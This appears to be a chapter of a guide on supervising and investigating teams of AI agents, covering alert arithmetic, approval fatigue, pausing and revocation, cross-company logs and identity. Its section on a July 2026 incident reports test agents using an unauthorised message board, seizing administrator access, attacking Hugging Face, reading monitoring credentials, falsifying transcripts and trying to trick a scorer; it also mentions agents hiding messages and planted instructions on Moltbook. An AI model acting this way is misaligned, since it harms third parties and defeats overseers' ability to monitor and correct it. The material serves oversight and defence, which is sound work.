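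3. **Work backwards from the harm.** Follow the links from the last event, and add events from outside the team, such as the colleague's refund on Monday.
4. **Compare each step with the agent's role.** Record what the agent received, what it did and what its instructions required. Note any check that nobody had the job of making.
5. **List every candidate.** Include each step or missing check whose correction would have prevented the harm. For a long log, a model can suggest candidates, but a person should verify each one against the original entries.
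6. **Test the candidates.** Re-run the task several times in a simulated environment with one correction at a time. If this isn't possible, label the conclusion as unconfirmed. If no single correction works, test changes to shared limits or rules.
7. **Identify who is accountable.** Use the principal, the permission and the roles assigned in advance, and keep this finding separate from the causal one.
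8. **Choose the correction and try it on other cases.** The earliest decisive step isn't always the best place for it. Telling records-2 to distrust old notes would address E4, but a refund limit in the payment system would also stop second refunds that begin with a different mistake.

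## Supervising a team while it works

Ana's investigation started after the harm, but a supervisor can also use the same log to make decisions while the team is running. In complaint 417, an alert about the £120 total would have come too late to stop the second refund, but Ana could have held any further payments by the same team.

Agents work faster than people can read. One failure Reid and colleagues examine is saturated oversight, where agents do more than people can review in time to intervene. Much of live supervision is therefore deciding which few log entries a person should see.

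### From log entries to alerts

The simplest method is a fixed rule that ordinary software applies to every entry, such as "raise an alert if total refunds on an order exceed its price". Rules are fast and always give the same result for the same input, but they only catch problems that somebody anticipated.

Some rules rarely raise false alarms because they flag only actions that no legitimate task involves. After the July 2026 incident described later in this section, OpenAI decided to add "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems. In Ana's company, a tripwire could be an invented customer record. No real complaint refers to it, so an agent that opens it has almost certainly strayed from its task.

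An automated monitor is usually a language model or a statistical classifier that estimates how likely an entry is to be part of something harmful. It can catch cases that no rule describes, such as a reply that promises a customer a discount the company doesn't offer. It also misses some harmful actions and flags some harmless ones. OpenAI's monitors examine tool calls, sequences of activity and, where available, the model's written reasoning. This reasoning can reveal a plan but isn't reliable enough to use alone.

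A monitor that reads the log after each action can only limit further harm, while one that checks each action beforehand slows the team down. A compromise is to check only risky actions in advance. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a mode in which a second model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks a risky call or asks the user. Ana's engineers could review payments this way and leave database reads to a monitor that runs a few seconds behind.

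### Conduct that shows only across the team

Suppose refunds above £100 need Ana's approval. Within ten minutes, five payments agents each send a £40 refund to the same bank account, each for a different order. Each refund is below the limit and follows a plausible complaint, so a reviewer who reads one agent's log sees a routine payment. The £200 total appears only when software groups the team's payments by account.

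Agreement between agents can be misleading for a similar reason. The orchestrator might ask all three copies of the records agent about an order and get the same answer from each. If records-2 and records-3 had read the answer from records-1 and repeated it, only one agent would have checked, even though each log would look fine on its own.

A map of which agents message each other makes such links visible. Monitoring software draws a point for each agent and an arrow for each message, using the sender, recipient and trace identifier in the log. It can also add an arrow when one agent reads a file that another wrote. It then compares the map with how the team is supposed to work. In Ana's team, messages should run between the orchestrator and the other agents, so an arrow from records-1 to records-3 is unexpected. Other warning signs include an agent that suddenly gives instructions to many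 others and a link between agents working on unrelated tasks.

The software can draw this map without reading the messages, which saves computing time and protects customers' privacy. However, the map can't show whether a contact is harmful, and it omits any channel that nobody records. Reid and colleagues also worry about agents that hide messages inside ordinary-looking text. A map would show that two such agents were in contact but wouldn't reveal their hidden messages.

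### The arithmetic of alerts

Suppose Ana's company expands, and its agents now take 6,000 actions an hour, of which 6 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. On average, an hour looks like this:

| | Actions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 6 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Harmless | 5,994 | 119.9 | 5,874.1 |
| Total | 6,000 | 125.3 | 5,874.7 |

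The monitor raises about 125 alerts, of which about 5 are real. In general, if N is the number of actions, h the number of harmful ones, c the share of harmful actions the monitor catches and f the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags, then

**alerts = c × h + f × (N − h)**

The monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions. Because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about a thousand to one, only one alert in 23 points to a harmful action.

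If a reviewer can handle 40 alerts an hour, or one every 90 seconds, the company needs 125.3 ÷ 40 = 3.13 reviewers. Three people would fall behind by about five alerts an hour, so it needs a fourth. With two, the backlog would grow by 45 an hour. By the end of an eight-hour shift, 362 alerts would be waiting, and a new one would wait about four and a half hours for a review.

The workload depends mostly on the false alarm rate. A monitor that caught 99% of harmful actions would still raise about 126 alerts an hour. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless actions instead of 2%, it would raise about 35, few enough for one reviewer. But a monitor adjusted to flag less will usually miss more harmful actions. If its catch rate fell to 60%, 2.4 harmful actions an hour would get past it instead of 0.6.

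The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every real alert. If they recognise four out of five, they find 4.3 of the 6 harmful actions each hour, and the monitor or the reviewers miss the other 1.7. Alerts also arrive unevenly. One faulty instruction can trigger fifty within a minute, so the software should group alerts that share a cause and let a reviewer decide on them together.

### Sorting by risk

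Most of the 6,000 actions are probably searches and database reads. Suppose 600 of them change something outside the team, for example by making a payment, deleting data or messaging a customer, and that these include five of the six harmful actions. The same monitor would raise about 16 alerts an hour on these 600 actions, including 4.5 real ones. One person can review them in 25 minutes.

The other 5,400 actions produce about 109 alerts, of which 0.9 on average is real. The company could review only a sample of these alerts and accept that it will find some harmful actions late or not at all. This is risky when an apparently minor action prepares for a more serious one. For example, an agent that opens a hundred customer records may be about to send them somewhere. The software should therefore move an alert up the queue if it shares an agent, a task or a bank account with other alerts.

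Even a well-sorted queue can grow too long, so the company should decide in advance what happens then. Slowing the agents down is safer than letting waiting actions proceed unreviewed after a few minutes, which would be the worst choice. With four reviewers, Ana's company could stop issuing new payment permissions whenever alerts exceed 160 an hour. Customers would wait longer for refunds, and managers would see from the delays that they had too few reviewers, instead of finding out after a mistake.

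### Human approval and over-trust

A company can also require a person's approval before an agent acts, but in August 2026 NIST staff warned against relying too heavily on this. Agents often need access to new data or tools during a task, and people who receive too many requests develop consent fatigue. They click "allow" without reading, just to keep the work moving, even though asking them each time seems to keep someone accountable. NIST compares this to an attack on login systems in which a criminal who has a victim's password keeps sending confirmation requests until the victim accepts one.

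The log still records every click as an approval, so if Ana approves a hundred refunds in an afternoon without reading them, an investigator will find her name against each one. The approvals then undermine the accountability they were meant to provide. NIST's warning is based on experience with login systems and doesn't include a figure for how many requests are too many, so a company has to find its own limit. Very short decision times or a long run of approvals with no refusals would be signs that it has passed that limit.

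NIST also warns that an agent can use a request for help to ask for a password, which brings back the problem of shared logins.

NIST mentions one remedy called a "flight plan", a set of actions that a person approves before the agent starts. For complaint 417, Ana could approve a plan to check for earlier refunds and, if there were none, to refund up to £60. The team would ask her again only before departing from the plan. She would receive fewer requests, but the plan wouldn't have prevented the mistake unless it also specified where to check.

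An approval screen just before the payment could have helped, depending on what it displayed. Ana would have had no reason to refuse if it had shown only "Refund £60 on order 9021?", but she could have seen that the information was a day old if it had shown "No earlier refund found, according to a team note based on Monday's 09:10 records".

A reviewer who isn't tired can still trust an automated result too much. If a monitor labels an alert "low risk", she may look for reasons to agree. The software can reduce this danger by showing her the original log entries first and the monitor's rating only after she has decided. Managers can also check whether reviewers are paying attention by adding known errors to the queue, a method the section on testing describes.

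### Pausing, revoking access and rolling back

A pause stops an agent from starting new actions but keeps its context, so a reviewer can examine it and let it continue. Pausing suits uncertain alerts because it is easy to undo. It still causes problems, particularly if the agent has told a customer that a refund is coming and then stops before making it.

Revoking access is appropriate when an agent is probably compromised or keeps acting despite a pause. Revocation has to cover the agent's credentials, any permissions it passed on and, through the recursive shutdown described earlier, its sub-agents. Responders should save the agent's context and the log before they shut anything down.

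Rolling back works for files and settings as well as shared notes, but it can't recall an email or take money out of a customer's account. A person has to correct those actions separately, for example by asking the customer to return the second £60.

Someone must have the authority to do these things at any hour. If the person on duty needs 20 minutes to find a manager before pausing the payments agents, the agents will take 2,000 more actions at a rate of 6,000 an hour.

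### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The test used tens of thousands of agents that were meant to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of these agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the attacking agents used an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

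OpenAI's own technical report, published in August 2026, says that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. It also lists the signs that OpenAI had before and during the attack:

| Date | What people or monitoring tools saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to exchange messages in June |
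| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked agents' credentials and added restrictions; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
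| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 (UTC) | Responders began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Credentials in files the agents had stored matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

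On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents were involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The company did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened, and its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Some warnings did reach people, however. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the alert of 27 June, which was correct. Responders traced it to the right test and found the message board, but decided that the test could continue. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the board or how important the agents' communication was. Staff lacked a rule about which findings they had to escalate and to whom, and a better monitor would not have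 solved that problem.

Such a rule would have been easy to write in this case, because the agents were supposed to be isolated and any arrow on a map of their communication showed a violation. The rule would be harder to write for a team like Ana's, whose supervisors have to separate suspicious messages from normal ones. In early July, OpenAI treated the problem mainly as a weakness in one service and repaired it. Agents set up a new board on 8 July, a day after testing resumed.

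#### Stopping the agents

On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the test. During that time, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. Recorders' credentials therefore have to be kept out of agents' reach, along with the recorders themselves.

The agents had made credentials of their own, so revoking the access that OpenAI had granted would not have been enough. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. They also began rebuilding the affected systems instead of repairing them. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the research model's family, but on 29 July staff found another version still running. A complete register of running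 agents and models would have made it easier to find everything that needed to be shut down.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, which is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds, whereas on 27 June the test continued unless somebody decided to stop it.

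A company can apply this rule only to a small number of alerts. In the example with 125 alerts an hour, about 120 are false, and pausing the team for each one that a person couldn't quickly dismiss would halt its work. The rule can also leave agents an hour to act after detection, if both half-hours run out.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the incident and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents often described their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident, so the claim is little evidence of how well the system would detect unfamiliar misconduct. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did on 27 June.

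### What the investigators could reconstruct

OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI systems. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and joined as a contractor for METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

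The investigators worked mainly from two records. One was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of larger files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and written reasoning of one agent. OpenAI first gave them only about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators couldn't tell from this sample how many agents had used the board without joining the attack. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, including some transcripts from the first set.

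Wijk and colleagues traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and found a structure that no single transcript would have revealed. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed parts of this work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Of 533 agents that were on the board before the attack and still active during it, over 90% quickly joined in. A live map of messages could have shown much of this as it happened.

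The investigators also tested how complete their records were. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that their records covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board.

The transcripts had gaps that a better log would have avoided. They gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate these, and had only 20 exact times from OpenAI to check their method against. Resets of the agents' working environments had also erased parts of many transcripts. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale in the cases they found. OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The investigators didn't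 see OpenAI's report before publication, so their own report doesn't respond to this claim.

The two reports also differ on why the agents attacked, even though the agents' written reasoning was available. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to obtain solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Their evidence is that the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of setting up the board, well before the attack.

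### What they could not examine

OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind most of the attack and blocked even its own researchers from accessing it. The investigators therefore couldn't run the model to test whether it would behave the same way under different conditions. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions didn't cover the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that much of the commentary focused on these limits. Commentators asked why the investigators got only six days, and why OpenAI hadn't stopped the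 test once it knew about the message board.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say they marked every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services for free. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting and editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. They stand by their findings, but these conditions gave OpenAI more influence than it would have had over a fully independent inquiry.

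METR had described a more thorough kind of investigation shortly before this one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, which it expected to take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke with nine researchers in some depth and obtained most of the relevant transcripts, but they didn't get access to the main model, and its training was outside their scope.

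### Objections to letting AI read the records

Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that the transcripts contained about as much text as 10,000 novels. Someone who read one novel every working day would need about 40 years. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

These analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much to check properly.

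More worryingly, the analysis agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was a message board where other agents had given the approval. Albergotti compares this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers agreed to the plan. He takes the case as evidence against the hope that people can rely on AI to control other AI.

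Sloan raises two further objections in *digital pantograph*. A model that reads transcripts of closely related models might decide not to report what it finds. Even an honest model only answers the questions it receives, whereas a person reading the documents also thinks of new ones. Wijk and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They also argue that they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

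Some of their findings depend more on the AI analysis than others. The number of messages comes mainly from counting stored entries. Claims about the agents' motives rely more on summaries and on passages that the analysis agents selected, so they deserve less confidence. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, called the work a "slop-vestigation", partly in jest. His main conclusion was that nobody yet has a good way to understand or oversee what swarms of agents are doing and trying to achieve.

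Future investigators could have an unrelated model repeat the analysis and compare the results. They could also read a random sample of the original transcripts themselves before deciding what to ask, which would partly answer Sloan's second objection. In this case, though, even a 1% sample would have been as long as 100 novels.

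## Teams that span several organisations

OpenAI ran every agent in the July attack, but it connected them to the breach only when credentials in their files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face. Each company held part of the evidence, which is normal when the members of a team belong to different companies. Ana can't revoke a bank agent's credentials, correct its notes or read its log.

### Three settings

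Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and trusts them because it knows where they came from. Under federated governance, organisations control their own agents but accept common rules, either by agreement or as a condition of using a marketplace. In open environments, agents interact on public networks where nobody sets the rules, and it is safest to assume that a stranger's agent may be hostile.

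A company enters a setting by deciding where to deploy its agents, however capable they are. It can also misjudge which setting it is in. For example, the customer in complaint 417 might use his own agent to write to the shop, and Ana's agents would then be dealing with an agent that her company neither chose nor controls.

| Requirement | One organisation | Shared rules | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|
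| Identity | The company names every agent | Each company names its own agents, and partners agree whose names to accept | A stranger's agent may have no name that anyone can check |
| Authority | One server grants and cancels permissions | Each company limits its own agents, but their commitments bind it to partners | A company can only limit what its own agents do and accept |
| Memory | The company can correct or delete any entry | Correcting a partner's copy needs the partner's help | Whatever an agent sends is out of reach |
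| Log | One linked trace | Several partial logs that need a common reference | The company's own half |

Mistakes also become harder to undo. Once another company has shipped goods or paid a customer because of what Ana's agents said, she needs that company's cooperation to reverse the result. Similarly, if a customer has consented to only one use of his details, the shop can't enforce that limit inside another company's systems. Reid and colleagues recommend that partners map in advance which data they will exchange, so that each can check the transfers against its own legal duties and contracts.

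Two agents can use the same message format and still differ on what a word means. If the bank writes "refunded" when it sends the money, but the shop's agents take the word to mean that the customer has received it, they will record the money as received before it arrives.

On open networks, a source can change after an agent has checked it. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A separate disclosure showed that people could edit existing posts there without logging in. A memory entry based on such a post should therefore include a copy or a hash of the text as well as the post's address.

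Reid and colleagues describe two options for a company that still wants to work in the open. It can restrict its agents to a narrow job with few tools, so that a hostile stranger gains little by misleading them. Or it can let them act more freely and join others in adopting voluntary standards for identity and conduct. Most of the infrastructure for the second option doesn't exist yet.

### Complaint 417 with a bank's agent

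Suppose Ana's shop has no payments agent and sends refund requests to its bank's agent. Her colleague made Monday's refund through a different payment company, so the bank has no record of it.

The shop has to prove that the request comes from its orchestrator, that someone entitled to order refunds approved it, and that it concerns a payment the bank handled. It doesn't have to send the complaint or the team's notes. The exchange could go as follows:

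1. Before any refund, the two companies sign an agreement. The shop gives the bank the public key it uses to vouch for its agents and a list of roles that may order refunds.
2. At 10:00 Ana approves the task. The shop signs a permission for one refund of up to £60 on order 9021, valid until 10:30.
3. At 10:05 the orchestrator signs a request that contains the permission, the amount, the reference of the original payment, a trace identifier and a number it will never use again.
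4. The bank checks that the shop vouches for this orchestrator and hasn't withdrawn its identity. It checks that the permission covers the request and that nobody has used it before. It also checks that total refunds through the bank wouldn't exceed the original payment.
5. At 10:06 the bank's agent signs a statement of the terms, "£60 to the original card at 10:26", and the orchestrator signs the same statement.
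6. The bank waits 20 minutes, sends the money and signs a receipt.

Steps 5 and 6 follow two recommendations from Reid and colleagues. Both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format before either side is committed, and a clearance period gives people time to intervene. Ana could cancel at 10:15 if she heard about Monday's refund by then.

In this case nobody tells her, every check passes, and the customer again receives £120. The bank would have refused if the colleague's refund had gone through it too, because the two refunds would have exceeded the original payment. But only the shop could have known about both refunds, so the bank's checks don't replace the shop's own.

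Parts of this exchange already have technical specifications. South describes FAPI, an established security profile for high-risk financial connections, whether or not they involve agents. It requires tokens tied to their holder and strict records of consent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol is designed for purchases made through agents. The user first signs an "intent mandate" with her instructions, and then a "cart mandate" for the specific purchase. An agent may create the cart mandate itself if the purchase exactly meets the conditions of the intent mandate. For a refund, Ana's permission and the signed terms would play roles similar to those of the two mandates.

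The token exchange described earlier can also work between companies. Under a proposed method that South describes, the bank's authorisation server swaps the shop's token for one that the bank's systems can read and that still names the user and the agent.

### Joining two partial logs

The shop's log now ends with the orchestrator's request, and the bank's log begins there. When nobody can connect such records, Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. They propose that each company sign the log section covering its own agents, and that a shared identity system connect the sections.

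The trace identifier helps an investigator find the relevant entries, but an agent could attach the wrong one. The hash of the signed request is a firmer link, because both companies store it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Identity Framework*, proposes log entries that hold hashes of the request and the response instead of their text, which lets two companies compare an exchange without showing its contents. For complaint 417, the investigator could receive these entries:

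| Entry | Time | From | What she sees | What the owner can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | 10:02 | Shop | records-2 reads Monday's note | Other text in its context |
| E4 | 10:02 | Shop | It answers "no refund issued" | Nothing |
| E5 | 10:05 | Shop | The refund request and its hash | Customer's name and complaint |
| B1 | 10:05 | Bank | The same hash, and which checks passed | Rules for detecting fraud |
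| B2 | 10:06 | Both | The terms, with both signatures | Card number |
| B3 | 10:26 | Bank | £60 sent | Account number |

Each company also sends a Merkle proof for every entry, which shows that the entry was in the log when the company last deposited a hash with an outside witness. This prevents either company from then rewriting its half for the investigation. If the investigator needs an item that a company left out, she requests only that item and checks it against the hash in the entry. Companies need to add a random value to short items, such as card numbers, before hashing them, as described earlier.

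She can now trace the payment at B3 back through the request to the outdated note. Neither log contains Monday's refund, so she still has to get that from the shop's accounts.

A company could withhold an entry that embarrasses it, but the signed receipts limit this. If the bank denied making the payment, the shop could produce the receipt and ask for the entry behind it.

Some patterns are visible to only one partner. If the five £40 refunds to one account in the earlier example came from five different shops, each shop would see one routine refund and only the bank would see all five. Reid and colleagues therefore want agreements to require participants to report incidents to one another, and propose monitoring that combines data from all participants.

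### When signed records conflict

If the bank signs the record "£60 sent at 10:26", it can't easily disown it later. But as Reid and colleagues note, the signature doesn't prove that the money moved. The bank may have made a mistake, or someone may have taken over the program that signs its records.

Sharif distinguishes attestation, a claim that is only as trustworthy as the party making it, from evidence, which others can check without trusting that party. He counts a hashed record of a request and its response as evidence that the exchange took place. That is too strong if one company makes the record alone, because it could invent both messages and hash them. The hash would prove only that nobody had changed the messages since. The record is more convincing if the other party to the exchange, which has different interests, signs the same content.

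What to do about a conflict depends on what the records disagree about:

- **The amount.** The shop's log has a request for £60 and the bank's has one for £160. The bank must produce the request with the shop's signature. If the signature is valid for £160, the shop has to explain it, for example by showing that someone had stolen its key.
- **A cancellation.** The shop signed a cancellation at 10:15, and the bank has no record of it. Both logs may be honest, because the message may have got lost. The agreement can prevent this dispute by stating that a cancellation counts only once the bank has signed for it. The shop's software then knows that it must try again or alert a person.
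- **The payment.** The bank's log says the money went out, but the customer says it never arrived. The records of the customer's own bank can settle this, since neither party to the dispute wrote them.
- **The meaning.** Both logs contain the same words, and the companies read them differently. Only definitions agreed in advance help here.

Reid and colleagues advise partners to name an arbitrator in advance and to agree what counts as evidence. Such procedures work at human speed. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. The seller has a genuine agreement, so the company's only recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

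### Three ways to recognise another company's agents

The bank could accept the shop's agents only because it already had the shop's public key. The identity methods described earlier assume that one company controls the machines. South notes that systems such as SPIFFE don't extend naturally to organisations that can't see each other's infrastructure. Even if the bank can verify the shop's certificate, it has to take the shop's word for the checks behind it.

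In a shared system, one authority issues identities to every participant's agents, as a marketplace could do for its sellers. Alternatively, companies can keep issuing their own identities and recognise each other's, which is called federation.

The third approach uses decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials. An agent's software creates a pair of keys and an identifier linked to the public key, without asking any authority. With these, the agent can prove only that it holds the same key as before. A verifiable credential adds a signed statement from somebody else, such as "this agent acts for Ana's shop". The agent can present it to a bank that has never dealt with the shop. Some credentials also allow the single-fact proofs mentioned earlier.

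| | Shared authority | Mutual recognition | Decentralised identifiers and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank must trust | The authority | Each partner's own checks | Whoever signed the credential |
| Withdrawing an identity | The authority does it in one place | The issuer has to notify its partners | Nobody knows everyone who might rely on it |
| Main weakness | One failure affects everybody | The number of agreements | Few issuers that strangers trust |
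| Best suited to | A marketplace | A shop and its bank | Strangers, once trusted issuers exist |

If every pair of companies makes its own agreement, n companies need n(n − 1)/2 agreements, so ten companies need 45 and a hundred need 4,950. With a shared authority, each company makes only one. Federations can reduce the number of agreements by having a common body vouch for their members, but the members then have some dependence on a central authority again.

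Decentralised identifiers avoid that dependence, but Reid and colleagues point out that there is no widely trusted issuer of credentials for agents. A commercial platform has no incentive to vouch for agents it doesn't run. Revoking credentials is also difficult, so current systems make them expire quickly, which is awkward for an agent that runs for months.

Many services couldn't check such credentials anyway. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools through MCP and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, signed messages or protection against replayed requests. He works for a security company, so the exact figure needs independent confirmation.

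Mutual recognition is the obvious choice for the shop and its bank because they already have a contract that each can enforce against the other.

### Reputation

The bank can't tell from a valid credential whether an agent behaves well. A reputation system collects reports of an agent's past conduct and shows them to others who may deal with that agent. The bank could use these reports to ask more questions of an orchestrator that often requests refunds and later cancels them, even though every request was authorised.

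Sharif suggests basing such a judgement on how long the agent has been known, what it has done, what others report about it, whether it runs a verified version of its software, and who issued its identity. He would let trust fall faster than it rises. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) similarly want trust in agents that supply knowledge to depend on demonstrated competence and on claims that others can test.

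Reports are easy to fake if new identities are easy to create. Suppose a supplier's agent has received four honest reports, one of them favourable, so its score is 25%. Its operator registers 96 more agents, and each files a favourable report, which raises the score to 97%. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

The remedy is to link every identity to a verified principal and count one report per principal. The 96 false reports then count as one, so two of five principals are favourable and the score is 40%. If the system also ignores reports about an agent from its own principal, the score returns to 25%. Such links are rare on open networks. Reid and colleagues report that researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook. Running many agents isn't fraud in itself, but a system that counts agents would give those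 few people a great many votes.

A genuine history can mislead too. An agent may behave well until the stakes are high and then cheat, which Reid and colleagues call last-mile betrayal. A hundred honest £10 sales are weak evidence that a £10,000 sale will be honest, so a company should limit how much it risks on any one counterparty, even one with a high score. Language model summaries can also distort honest reports, because they tend to give praise more weight than criticism. Reid and colleagues know of no deployed reputation system that both resists fake identities and deals with this bias.

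When an agent's model changes, the old model's record is weak evidence about the new one. But if the agent's score resets with each update, an operator can erase a bad record by installing an update. It would be better to store the model version with each report, give reports on earlier versions less weight when predicting the agent's behaviour, and keep the whole history on the principal's record. The principal is the company behind the agent, which remains the same through updates, and people can sue it.

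### Blockchain or outside witnesses

If one company keeps the log for everybody, it could show the shop one version and the bank another. If each company instead keeps its own log and deposits hashes of it with an outside witness, a partner can check the version it is shown against those hashes, and two different versions can't both match. Besides the witnesses described earlier, Sharif suggests public append-only logs. Certificate Transparency, which lets anyone examine the certificates issued to websites, shows that a public log can serve this purpose without a blockchain.

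A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and extend by a fixed procedure, so that no single participant can change or withhold entries. Zhu, Li and colleagues (*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, 2026) argue that blockchains suit networks whose members share no identity provider, permission rules, audit system or means of payment. The ledger could hold identities, permissions, records of where information came from, and reputations. It could also run smart contracts, which are programs that release a payment when agreed conditions are met.

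Zhu and colleagues accept that a blockchain can't determine whether an agent's reasoning is correct, whether information is true or whether a tool call is safe. It would preserve a false record, such as "no refund issued", as reliably as a true one. The team would still need access control, monitoring and protection for private data.

Permanence also causes problems. A company can't delete a customer's details from copies it doesn't control, so it should put only hashes on a public ledger. The ledger then gives the log little more than another witness would. A smart contract that pays refunds immediately also leaves Ana no time to cancel a mistaken one, unless its designers build in a delay.

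The shop and the bank can agree on a witness in their contract, so they don't need a blockchain. A blockchain makes more sense for companies in several countries that can't agree on a witness, and Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend it only in that case. Those companies still have to agree on which ledger to use and how to decide who is behind each identity on it.

### Internet standards

Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF. An individual draft carries no endorsement and expires after at most six months unless its authors renew it. If a working group adopts a draft, the group has agreed to work on the subject, but the text can still change completely.

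Sharif's framework, dated 26 August 2026, is a draft of this kind, to be cited only as work in progress. It describes its hash chain in two inconsistent ways, an error that shows why review matters. In one place, each log entry includes a hash of the whole previous entry, but in another, it includes a hash of only the previous request and response. With the second version, somebody could change the time or the agent's name in an old entry without breaking the chain.

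In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) address partial logs. They argue that an audit must link what the user intended, what she delegated, what the system authorised and what the agent did. Their May 2026 paper is also an individual draft without endorsement.

Another proposal, from Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, has advanced further. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* applies existing standards for software identity and permissions to agents instead of inventing new protocols. By September, the IETF's working group on software identity, WIMSE, had adopted the proposal and replaced it with its own draft, which is not yet a standard. The group's draft format for software credentials was in final review within the group in July, and its authors hoped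 to finish before the next meeting, according to IETF meeting notes.

There is less agreement about how agents should communicate. At an IETF session in Vienna on 23 July, participants considered whether to set up a working group on this. The draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (IETF, 2026) record strong support for forming a group but not for its proposed scope, and divided views on what it should produce. The session's slides assign agent discovery and secure collaboration between agents to separate discussions, while the IETF's OAuth group is working on how agents receive permission to act for users.

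The Internet Society lists a March session to coordinate the IETF's work on agents with efforts at the web standards body W3C, the mobile network body 3GPP and the Linux Foundation. In April, a W3C community group heard about MCP-I, a framework for agents that carry proof of their identity and delegated authority from one system to another. According to W3C's minutes *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026), MCP-I's developers have donated it to other bodies and hope it will become a standard.

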